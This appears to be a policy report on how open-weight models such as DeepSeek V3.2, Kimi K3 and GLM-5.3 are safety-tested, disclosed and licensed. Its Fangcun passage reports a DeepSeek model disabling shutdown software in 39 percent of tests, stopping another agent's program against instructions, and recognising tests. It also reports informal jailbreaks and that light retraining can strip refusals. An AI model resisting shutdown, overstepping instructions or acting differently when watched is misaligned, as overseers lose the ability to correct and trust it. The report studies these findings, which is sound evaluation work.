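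A published safety framework, in which a developer commits in advance to certain safeguards if a model has certain dangerous abilities, would have given outsiders a basis for judging V3.2's risk. DeepSeek had none, according to an index of AI companies' safety practices that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released in the same week as the model. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai had none either. No company in the index, Chinese or American, scored above a C. The reviewers praised the Chinese companies for some practices that Beijing requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. These rules help to hold a company to account once people are using its model, but they don't show what an attacker could do with the weights.

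### How rarely Chinese developers publish results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, and the other 13 had some disclosure that apparently fell short of a result.

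The firm searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. It counted any figure or substantive conclusion on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities, if it was about a named model. It did not count general claims that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe, so DeepSeek's statement about its own practice would not have qualified.

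One counting rule makes the share look especially small. As Arab 48 explains, SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that published a model in ten sizes and reported tests of only the largest would get credit for one release in ten. The 857 also include 116 research models, as well as models that predate ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by their share of releases with results, because companies divide their models into versions differently. It also stresses that it may have missed results for models that developers did test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count cannot show whether Chinese developers are worse, or by how much.

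The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests of dangerous abilities across cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how anyone counts sizes and versions. A developer could still have published tests in one or two of these areas without contradicting it.

Chinese developers are under little legal pressure to do more. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks from a model's abilities. The latest version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, includes models that deceive evaluators or conceal their abilities in its list of risks, but it creates no duties for the developers of highly capable models. ChinAI's *CAICT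 launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a voluntary scheme in which CAICT, a state research institute, invited Chinese companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

A little arithmetic shows why a missing result tells outsiders so little when most results are missing. Let t be the share of releases that developers test, and r the share for which they publish a result. If nobody publishes a result without testing, the share of silent releases that a developer did in fact test is

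(t − r) / (1 − r).

SemiAnalysis's count puts r, the share of releases that came with safety results, at 0.036. If developers test half of their releases, they have tested 48 percent of those released without results. If they test 90 percent, that figure is just under 90 percent. In either case, a missing result should hardly change the estimate of whether a developer tested its model. If developers instead tested 90 percent of their releases and published results for 80 percent (both figures are invented), they would have tested only half of the releases without results, and a missing result would be a warning sign. Each developer that publishes its results therefore makes missing results from the others a little easier to interpret.

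### What model cards contain instead

The SemiAnalysis count includes any safety result, even a simple score for refusing harmful requests. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the RAND Corporation, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices developed around closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches (PE1 to PE4) and use them to assess 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

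This fits the earlier finding that only one of ten widely downloaded families came with tampering tests, though the two reviews are not fully independent because Stephen Casper worked on both. Open-weight models also carry a distinctive risk besides tampering. Casper and colleagues point out that many people, sometimes in several countries, often handle such a model before it reaches a user. Any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it may be hard to work out afterwards who was responsible.

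*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376, or 75 percent, had a card with safety-specific fields.

That figure is compatible with SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent because the two teams examined different models and looked for different things. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words related to safety, not test results. They found at least one term connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the cards of 256 models, but a card that only warns of such a danger counts the same as one that reports a test for it. They also found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model may produce harmful content. The developers do not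 explain how they tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards fail, so nobody else can repeat the test.

Model cards also tend to leave out where a model's behaviour came from. Developers often train one model on the output of another but rarely disclose this in any standard way. A user may then be unable to tell whether the developer designed a model's refusals of certain requests or the model learned them from another company's model.

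Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A developer can evidently attract many users without documenting the risks of its models, so user demand is unlikely to lead developers to document them.

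The licences do not make up for sparse model cards. Of the 500 models, 61 percent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, and only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that permissive licences grant such broad rights that a separate policy can hardly restrict them. A company that wants to host a Qwen model can therefore read both the card and the licence and still not know whether the policy binds it.

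*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers a different set of harms, including bias, breaches of privacy and environmental damage, but not areas such as biological weapons. The study compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 later sources (248 in the 2026 version), mostly by outsiders. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had become less common over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and rigorously.

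Only the developers could report some other facts with authority, such as where the training data came from, what the training cost and who moderated the content. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped win customers or were required by law. Neither motive is strong for a developer like DeepSeek, which already has many users and faces no Chinese rule requiring it to publish a risk assessment.

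### What outsiders found in DeepSeek's models

Several groups have tested DeepSeek's models on their own initiative. Researchers at the China Media Project, who write Lingua Sinica, tried DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released before V3.2, on the company's own website, where the risk control system was presumably running. They reported getting accurate instructions for making explosives, poisons and illegal drugs in about five minutes. The check was informal, but it cast doubt on the claim that DeepSeek had solved the problem.

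Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, tested V3.2 Exp, an experimental forerunner of the December model. It judged 94 percent of the model's responses safe and scored it 87 percent for resisting jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*. On jailbreak resistance, Anthropic's Claude scored 100 percent and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 42 percent. Even if the models were the same, these results would be compatible with what the China Media Project found in R1, because an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work.

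Holistic AI's figures were the closest thing outsiders had to an advance safety result for V3.2. They were a rough guide at best, because they came from a different version and covered only how the unmodified model responds to prompts.

Third-party scores on tests of dangerous knowledge are harder to find. Wallace and colleagues published some for DeepSeek R1-0528, but only because OpenAI needed a model to compare with gpt-oss.

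The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. It examined the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models, using both its own tests and Z.ai's published results. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model than V3.2. A comment on the forum post *how far behind are open models* gives V4 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as 46 percent, against 63 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

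The two American models had scored about 69 and 85 percent in official tests, so CAISI's setup was different. A reply to the comment cautions against mixing the two sets of results. Even within CAISI's results, the 17-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 shows only a difference in general reasoning.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran a broader set of tests in October 2026. Geo News (2026) reported that it put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations of its behaviour as an agent, carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision. The group tested whether the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. It used DeepSeek's public API, a form of hosted access, and said the company had given it no money, free computing time or special access.

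Fangcun found that the model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when its instructions explicitly required it to allow the shutdown. In another long task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that agent.

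The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that adding a single instruction prevents most of the problem, which is useful for anyone who runs the model to know. Businesses could have used this advice when DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, but they got it about ten days later.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found that several other Chinese models can also detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Good results from such models may therefore overstate how safely they behave in normal use.

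Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, starting 13 days before the release. Geo News does not explain the early start, though Fangcun may have begun with the older models it used for comparison. Because Fangcun used hosted access, its results don't cover modified copies. It also evaluated the model's conduct more than whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### Whether testing after release is good enough

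Supporters of open weights reply that publication makes independent testing possible. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia argues that a broad community of researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Nvidia makes the chips that run these models and stands to gain from their spread, but there is evidence for its argument. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best available, and Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders often test for social harms more thoroughly than developers do.

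Tests after release can also be useful. They can help companies that are still deciding whether to host the model, and security teams that need to know what attackers can now do. The results can embarrass a developer into doing better next time. A finding like Fangcun's is valuable, even if it arrives late, to the majority of users who never modify a model.

The reply is much weaker for deliberate misuse. By Fangcun's count, V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can access many models, in the week after its release. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there before Fangcun had finished testing. If testers then find a serious problem, withdrawing the weights comes too late. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model. People discovered only after its release that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Its publisher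 eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

DeepSeek also left the most expensive testing of V3.2 to outsiders, who could do it but might never do so. The China Media Project, Holistic AI and Fangcun looked mainly at refusals and conduct, which outsiders can test fairly cheaply. None of them reported retraining a DeepSeek model to see what dangerous skills it could acquire. That kind of test takes expertise, computing time and suitable questions, and no outsider has a duty to pay for it.

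Testing by the developer would not have settled everything either, because a reassuring result does not prove that a model is safe. Zhang notes that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Tests before release are still worth insisting on if their main use is to detect danger, because the developer can still act on what they find.

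DeepSeek would not have to give up much to allow this. Fangcun did its tests in three weeks through a public interface, without the company's help. A staged release, with a few weeks of hosted access before the weights were published, would leave time for similar tests. British and American government bodies have recognised that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards available, but according to Zhang there is no clear procedure for doing so, and the developer would therefore still decide whether to act on a bad result.

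## Kimi K3 and three October 2026 releases that disclosed in different orders

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened its Kimi K3 model to the public in July 2026, eleven days before it published the weights. British and American government testers measured the model's hacking skills and published their results four days before the weights came out. But Moonshot withheld the licence and the number of active parameters until the day it released the weights. DeepSeek could have given testers a similar chance to test V3.2 before its weights were released. In October, Reflection AI, Mistral and Meta also announced or released open-weight models. Each disclosed information in a different order, so outsiders lacked different facts about each model.

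### What Moonshot disclosed on each date

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave a context length of a million tokens and a total of 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model yet. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters. Moonshot also said it had trained the model to work with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and recommended running it on 64 or more accelerators, the chips used to run large AI models. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July.

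Outsiders could therefore estimate how much memory the model would need well before they could download it, but not how much computation it would take. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article written before the weights came out, listed the active parameter count, the training data and the licence among the things Moonshot had not disclosed. It estimated 50 billion active parameters, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card later gave the true figure as 104 billion. The article's calculation leaves out the parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers and two experts that the model always uses. Anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the computation per token by about half.

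There was also confusion about the licence. On 18 July, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called the model open source, although Moonshot had not yet published any terms. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had promised an open-source licence, but the launch post called the model "open" without naming a licence. Two days before the release, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), the page that would hold the weights, had a countdown and a promise of "open weights" but no licence or model card. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently describing the model as "open weight" in its own materials. Some people probably took "open" to mean more than Moonshot had committed to.

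Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised, with the model card, a 47-page technical report and its own licence. The model's size and context length matched the announcement. In the report, Moonshot explained how it had trained the model and what is needed to run it.

Kimi K3's model card has no safety section. It contains dozens of benchmark scores, but the nearest thing to a safety result is in a footnote about Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks. The footnote gives the number of tasks, out of 80, that rival models refused or that triggered their safeguards: 14 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 for GPT-5.5. It gives no number for Kimi K3, which may mean the model refused nothing. The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers performance and efficiency but doesn't mention safety tests.

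At launch, Moonshot did warn users that Kimi K3 might make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions were unclear, because the company had trained it for long and difficult tasks. It advised businesses to set explicit limits in the model's instructions. This guidance helps honest operators but has little bearing on what an attacker could do.

The origin of Kimi K3's abilities is also disputed. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of training the model on the output of American models, including Fable 5. Outsiders can't confirm or rule this out from the weights alone.

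### What testers learned before the weights came out

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August. In one test, they gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. In the other, the model had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

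| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | Not given here | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills in June, so Kimi K3 was a clear step up from what people could already download, though it remained far behind the best closed models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate well, since this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The testers took it as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. They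 also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

The comparison with closed American models may understate the risk from Kimi K3. The testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets the models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without special access, the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest, depending on how well the closed models' safeguards hold.

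The attempts would not have cost much either. Moonshot charged between $0.30 and $15 per million tokens, depending on whether the tokens were repeated input, new input or output. The testers allowed up to 100 million tokens for each network attack, so an attempt that used them all would have cost between $30 and $1,500. If the attempt ran on Moonshot's own servers, the company could at least have noticed it and closed the account.

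The security company Irregular reached a similar view of the model's strengths in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models it had tested before. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages but solved none of the challenges in one set, whereas Kimi K3 could keep track of an attack across several systems and recover from setbacks. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed successes.

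Eleven days of hosted access were thus enough to produce a useful warning about one danger. The joint assessment did not cover biological or chemical weapons, and UK AISI and CAISI say the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which cyber tests they could run. They also could not retrain the model, so their scores are only a lower bound on what it can do. Moonshot kept to its release date after the results came out. It had not said in advance whether any result would make it delay the release.

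### The three October releases

The October releases show what outsiders gain and lose when a developer publishes things in a different order.

| Model | What came first | What was still missing then | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July: hosted access, total parameters, main design | Active parameters, licence, model card | 27 July, as promised |
| Reflection's Beam | 5 October: total and active parameters, licence; waiting list for early access | Weights, model card | Promised for later in October |
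| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October: hosted preview | Weights | Due on 27 October |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | Mid-October: weights, total and active parameters | Detailed evaluation report | Available from the start |

Reflection, an American company, disclosed in nearly the reverse order to Moonshot. According to Under30CEO (2026), it announced that Beam had 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and would be released under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also gave some details of the training, including the amount of data. A company that wanted to host Beam could plan its hardware and have its lawyers read the terms before the weights were public. But only people admitted from the waiting list could try the model, so most outsiders had to rely on Reflection's own scores.

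Those scores still allow a rough guess at marginal risk, at least for cyberattacks. Reflection reported that Beam scored 44.4 percent on DeepSWE, a programming test, and 80.1 percent on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Moonshot's model card gives 46.2 and 82.7 percent for GLM-5.2 on the same tests, and 67.5 and 88.3 percent for Kimi K3. If these figures are comparable, people could already download better programming models than Beam, so Beam seems unlikely to add much to what a skilled hacker with plenty of hardware can do. It could still help a hacker with less hardware, because it is less than a fifth of Kimi K3's size.

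Mistral, a French company, gave outsiders the longest public testing period of the four, with three weeks between the hosted preview of Large 4 and the scheduled release of its weights. Fangcun AI needed about three weeks for its 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. An independent group that started promptly could therefore have had results for Large 4 by the release, provided that the preview and the published weights were the same model.

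Meta's order was the least helpful for judging risk in advance. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open and left the detailed evaluation report for later. Anyone could test the model immediately, but no finding in the report could affect the decision to publish. Reuters describes the model as an open-weight version of Meta's existing Muse Spark, so people had some idea of what to expect, but they could not assume that the two versions had the same abilities or safeguards.

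Meta appears to hold back some models because of risk. According to Business AM, Alexandr Wang, who speaks for the company on AI, said it generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta had recently launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. This suggests Meta thinks some level of ability is too high to publish. Without the evaluation report, outsiders could not tell how Muse Spark Open compared with that level.

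### Who could run or retrain the models

A model's size is among the most useful facts to know early, because it limits who can use the weights. If a model has N parameters and each takes up b bits, the weights need N × b / 8 bytes of memory. All the parameters count, even in a mixture-of-experts model, because any of the experts may be needed for the next token.

At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, so it would take at least ten to hold the weights. The actual download is larger. Willison gives its size as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because the compressed format stores some extra numbers and leaves parts of the model uncompressed. Holding that much takes twelve H200s, and the model needs further memory for the text it is working on. Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more accelerators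 is about serving many users efficiently.

Full retraining takes far more memory. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, because the training program has to store each weight at higher precision, along with several numbers that track how to change it. The table applies both calculations to the four models and to Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta published in August.

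| Model | Total parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 141 GB accelerators to hold them | The same, for full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 | 318 |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 | 114 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 3 | 93 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | 2 | 57 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 4 |

A good gaming computer can hold Muse Glimmer's weights, while Kimi K3 needs equipment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The same test score would be much more worrying in a model that millions of people can run at home than in one that needs a small data centre. Someone who tests a hosted model of unknown size can't tell which kind it will be once released, so they have to allow for both.

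Hardware is a weaker barrier than it appears from these figures, because people can rent it. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each accelerator, a group could rent the sixteen needed to run Kimi K3 privately for under $1,200 a day. The 318 accelerators for full retraining would cost about $160,000 a week, which rules out most individuals but not a well-funded company or a state. Attackers may not need full retraining, because light retraining is often enough to remove a model's refusals. Common methods of light retraining leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so they need much less memory.

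Compressing Kimi K3 further, to 2 bits per parameter, would shrink it to 700 GB, small enough to fit on five accelerators. It would lose some ability, and an outsider would have to test the compressed copy to find out how much. The hardware is also changing. Reuters reports that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, can run on two Apple Mac Studios, which are desktop computers. With the weights compressed to 4 bits and split evenly, each would have to hold 204 GB. A few years ago, an analyst might have assumed that a model this size could run only in a data centre.

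For most people, the easiest way to use Kimi K3 without special hardware is to let another company run it. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices. For users of these services, it matters who the hosts are and what they allow, which depends partly on the licence.

### What Moonshot requires of hosts

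The Kimi K3 licence is based on the MIT licence, a short open-source licence that lets people do almost anything with the software. Moonshot AI adds two main conditions for larger businesses.

The first concerns model-as-a-service businesses, which Moonshot defines as those that let others run or fine-tune a language model with real control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making commercial use of Kimi K3 or anything derived from it. The definition leaves out finished products with the model built into a particular feature, and services that only pass requests to another host.

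The second condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to a company's internal use, or to use through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2, had only the rule about displaying the name, so anyone who had guessed K3's terms from K2's would have missed the one that matters most to hosts. Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, calls the new threshold "comically low" and expects almost every cloud company that resells models to exceed it. Meta's Llama licence, by comparison, requires a commercial agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

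The reason was probably money, since training a model of this size is expensive and other companies had been earning money by hosting Chinese models without paying their developers. Moonshot was also so short of computing capacity that it had to stop accepting new customers for a while after the launch, so it needed other hosts and wanted a share of their income. Meta also put a clause on model-as-a-service businesses into the Muse Spark Open licence. Google, Amazon and the Dutch cloud company Nebius offer that model.

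### Where the licence affects risk

The obvious objection to considering any of this is that a licence will not deter someone planning a crime. The terms may not even bind all law-abiding users, because licences usually rest on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, argues in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026) that weights are basically data and contain no copyrightable work. If the courts agree, a developer would have to enforce its terms through contract law or some other right.

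This objection is right about people who download the weights and run them in private. But many people who misuse a model will prefer a hosted copy, for the same reasons as everyone else. A host can log what they do, filter dangerous requests, and close their accounts. CAISI noted when it assessed GLM-5.2 that people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards, and a hosting company can restore some of these. Large companies with a reputation to protect have the most reason to take these steps. A licence can influence which companies host a model, and therefore how much of its use anyone monitors.

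Kimi K3's licence requires nearly all the large hosts to agree terms with Moonshot, which could use those agreements to require monitoring or ban copies of the model with the refusals removed. The licence's definition of a model-as-a-service business suits this purpose because it covers services that offer direct control over the inputs and the option of fine-tuning, which a person intending misuse would want. The exemption for certified partners also gives big commercial users a reason to choose hosts that Moonshot has approved. But the public licence does not require hosts to monitor anything, and it does not indicate what the separate agreements contain.

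The clause also doesn't cover the most worrying hosts. A company with less than $20 million in revenue can offer Kimi K3, including a version with its refusals removed, without signing an agreement with Moonshot or even contacting it. If the clause discourages some large hosts, part of their business may go to small ones that monitor less. Conditions that apply to every host would be better for safety.

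Moonshot lists no prohibited uses. It tells users to obey the law and otherwise permits them to change the model and publish the result. Someone who removes the refusals from Kimi K3 and uploads the copy is therefore probably complying with the licence, if this is legal where they live. If a platform such as Hugging Face wanted to delete that copy, it would have to rely on its own rules.

These broad permissions let testers with the hardware retrain Kimi K3, try to draw out dangerous abilities and publish what they find without asking Moonshot first. The two conditions for large businesses would rarely affect such work. Casper and colleagues found that some other open-weight developers give testers much less freedom. Before 27 July, however, testers had no licence to consult and could use only the hosted model.

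The separate agreements may also make it easier for governments to intervene. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that American courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information, which the government may lack the power to prohibit. But a contract between an American cloud company and Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, and the US government could block it on national security grounds or put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Either step would remove Kimi K3 from large American hosts. People could still download the weights or use a host in another country, so it would restrict ordinary businesses more than determined attackers.

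Legal concerns about a custom licence can also slow a model's spread. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that such licences are often unfamiliar and hard to interpret, which creates a legal risk that a standard open-source licence does not. Cautious companies may prefer Beam, whose Apache 2.0 licence they already know, to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open. They could not make that comparison until Moonshot published Kimi K3's licence.

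### Whether the terms survive in modified copies

People often use modified copies of an open-weight model, so the terms have little effect unless they carry over to those copies. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced what happens to the terms that some developers set to limit harmful uses. They collected details of 2.14 million model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models people had made from which others. They found 1,916 original models with such limits and 133,812 descendants within ten steps. A fine-tuned copy of a model is one step away from it, and a compressed version of that copy is two.

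They then checked whether each descendant's licence still contained limits on harmful use. The share that did fell by half every 1.31 steps. On a curve that starts at 100 percent, the share after h steps is

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31),

which gives 59 percent after one step, 35 percent after two and 20 percent after three. The developer of a modified copy has to state the terms again for other people to see them, and many don't. The model's abilities need no such effort, because they are in the weights.

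Xu and colleagues also asked a broader question: could an outsider tell from public information what terms apply to a copy at all? They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence was missing or unclear, if one of its ancestors had that problem, or if it combined models with conflicting terms and there was too little information to resolve the conflict. The share of models that an outsider could decide about was

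D(h) = 1 − (share with missing evidence + share with ambiguous evidence).

An outsider could establish the terms for only 38 percent of the copies made directly from the original. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps away from the original, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth and 9 percent at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because the share drops below their chosen threshold of 20 percent there. The low share at the first step is arguably more important, because most copies are only a few steps from the original.

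Independent research supports the general pattern. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when programmers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5 percent of cases by putting a permissive licence on the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences on Hugging Face tend to change from commercial terms to more open ones as people adapt models, even though some, such as Google's Gemma licence, require anyone who passes on a modified copy to include the original agreement. Model cards also become shorter with each generation, so warnings about a model may disappear along with its terms.

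Merging the weights of several models into one makes the loss of limits on harmful use slightly more likely. When only some of the original models had such limits, 6.6 percent of the merged models ended up with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 percent when all the originals that could be checked had them. Xu and colleagues could not fully exclude the age of the models as an explanation for the difference.

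Xu and colleagues compared models with PyPI, a collection of Python software packages, to see whether the problem comes from openness in general. They started from packages under a strict licence that requires derived software to stay open, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They conclude that licence terms are better preserved in PyPI because each package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form. The comparison is imperfect because it uses a different measure and kind of term. The early losses are also large in both cases, so a machine-readable record seems to help mainly with distant copies.

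Xu and colleagues simulated three ways Hugging Face could require better licence records. In two of them, a copy with no licence would inherit terms from the models it came from. These rules did not move the horizon unless the platform applied them to more than half of the unlabelled models, because many of those models have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. The third rule required every model to have a declared licence and treated a model as restricted if its terms could not be inferred from any ancestor. Applying this rule to half of the unlabelled models moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps, and applying it to three-quarters moved it to 19.8. Part of this improvement arises because the rule gives a definite label to models whose real terms nobody knows, and some of those labels would be wrong.

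The study covers one platform at one moment, and it measures whether outsiders can see the terms, not whether they still apply in law. It also applies only indirectly to Kimi K3, because Moonshot's licence has no list of harmful uses to lose. The licence does require large hosts to sign an agreement, explicitly including for modified versions, and that requirement could disappear as copies are passed on. If it is passed on as poorly as the limits on harmful use, a cloud company that picks up a copy three or four steps removed may not know that it needs Moonshot's permission. Moonshot would then have no agreement through which to ask that company to monitor its users.

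## GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay for safety testing

On 14 August 2026, less than three weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at hacking. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, said that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) relays his comment from Reuters. Wagner's comment does not address the quality of Z.ai's tests, and he is not entirely independent, since Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

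During the delay, outsiders could use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers and knew a good deal about its predecessor, GLM-5.2. That knowledge turned out to be very useful for predicting GLM-5.3's size, but of little use for predicting its hacking skill or licence.

### The announcement and the release

Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But Z.ai writes in its *GLM-5.3* model card that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The biggest gains were in exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack.

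Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan, which started at $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 immediately. eWeek reports that Z.ai limited the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

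Sources give either 25 or 28 August as the release date. The deadline was 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze, says that Z.ai's Hugging Face page still listed nothing newer than GLM-5.2 on 18 August and that the weights came out on 25 August. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3* record shows that Z.ai created the model's page early that day.

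The delay therefore lasted eleven days, as long as Moonshot had withheld the weights of Kimi K3 without giving a safety reason. Z.ai had given subscribers access to its previous release, GLM-5.2, on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), so it waited about eight days longer with GLM-5.3.

### What outsiders had in the meantime

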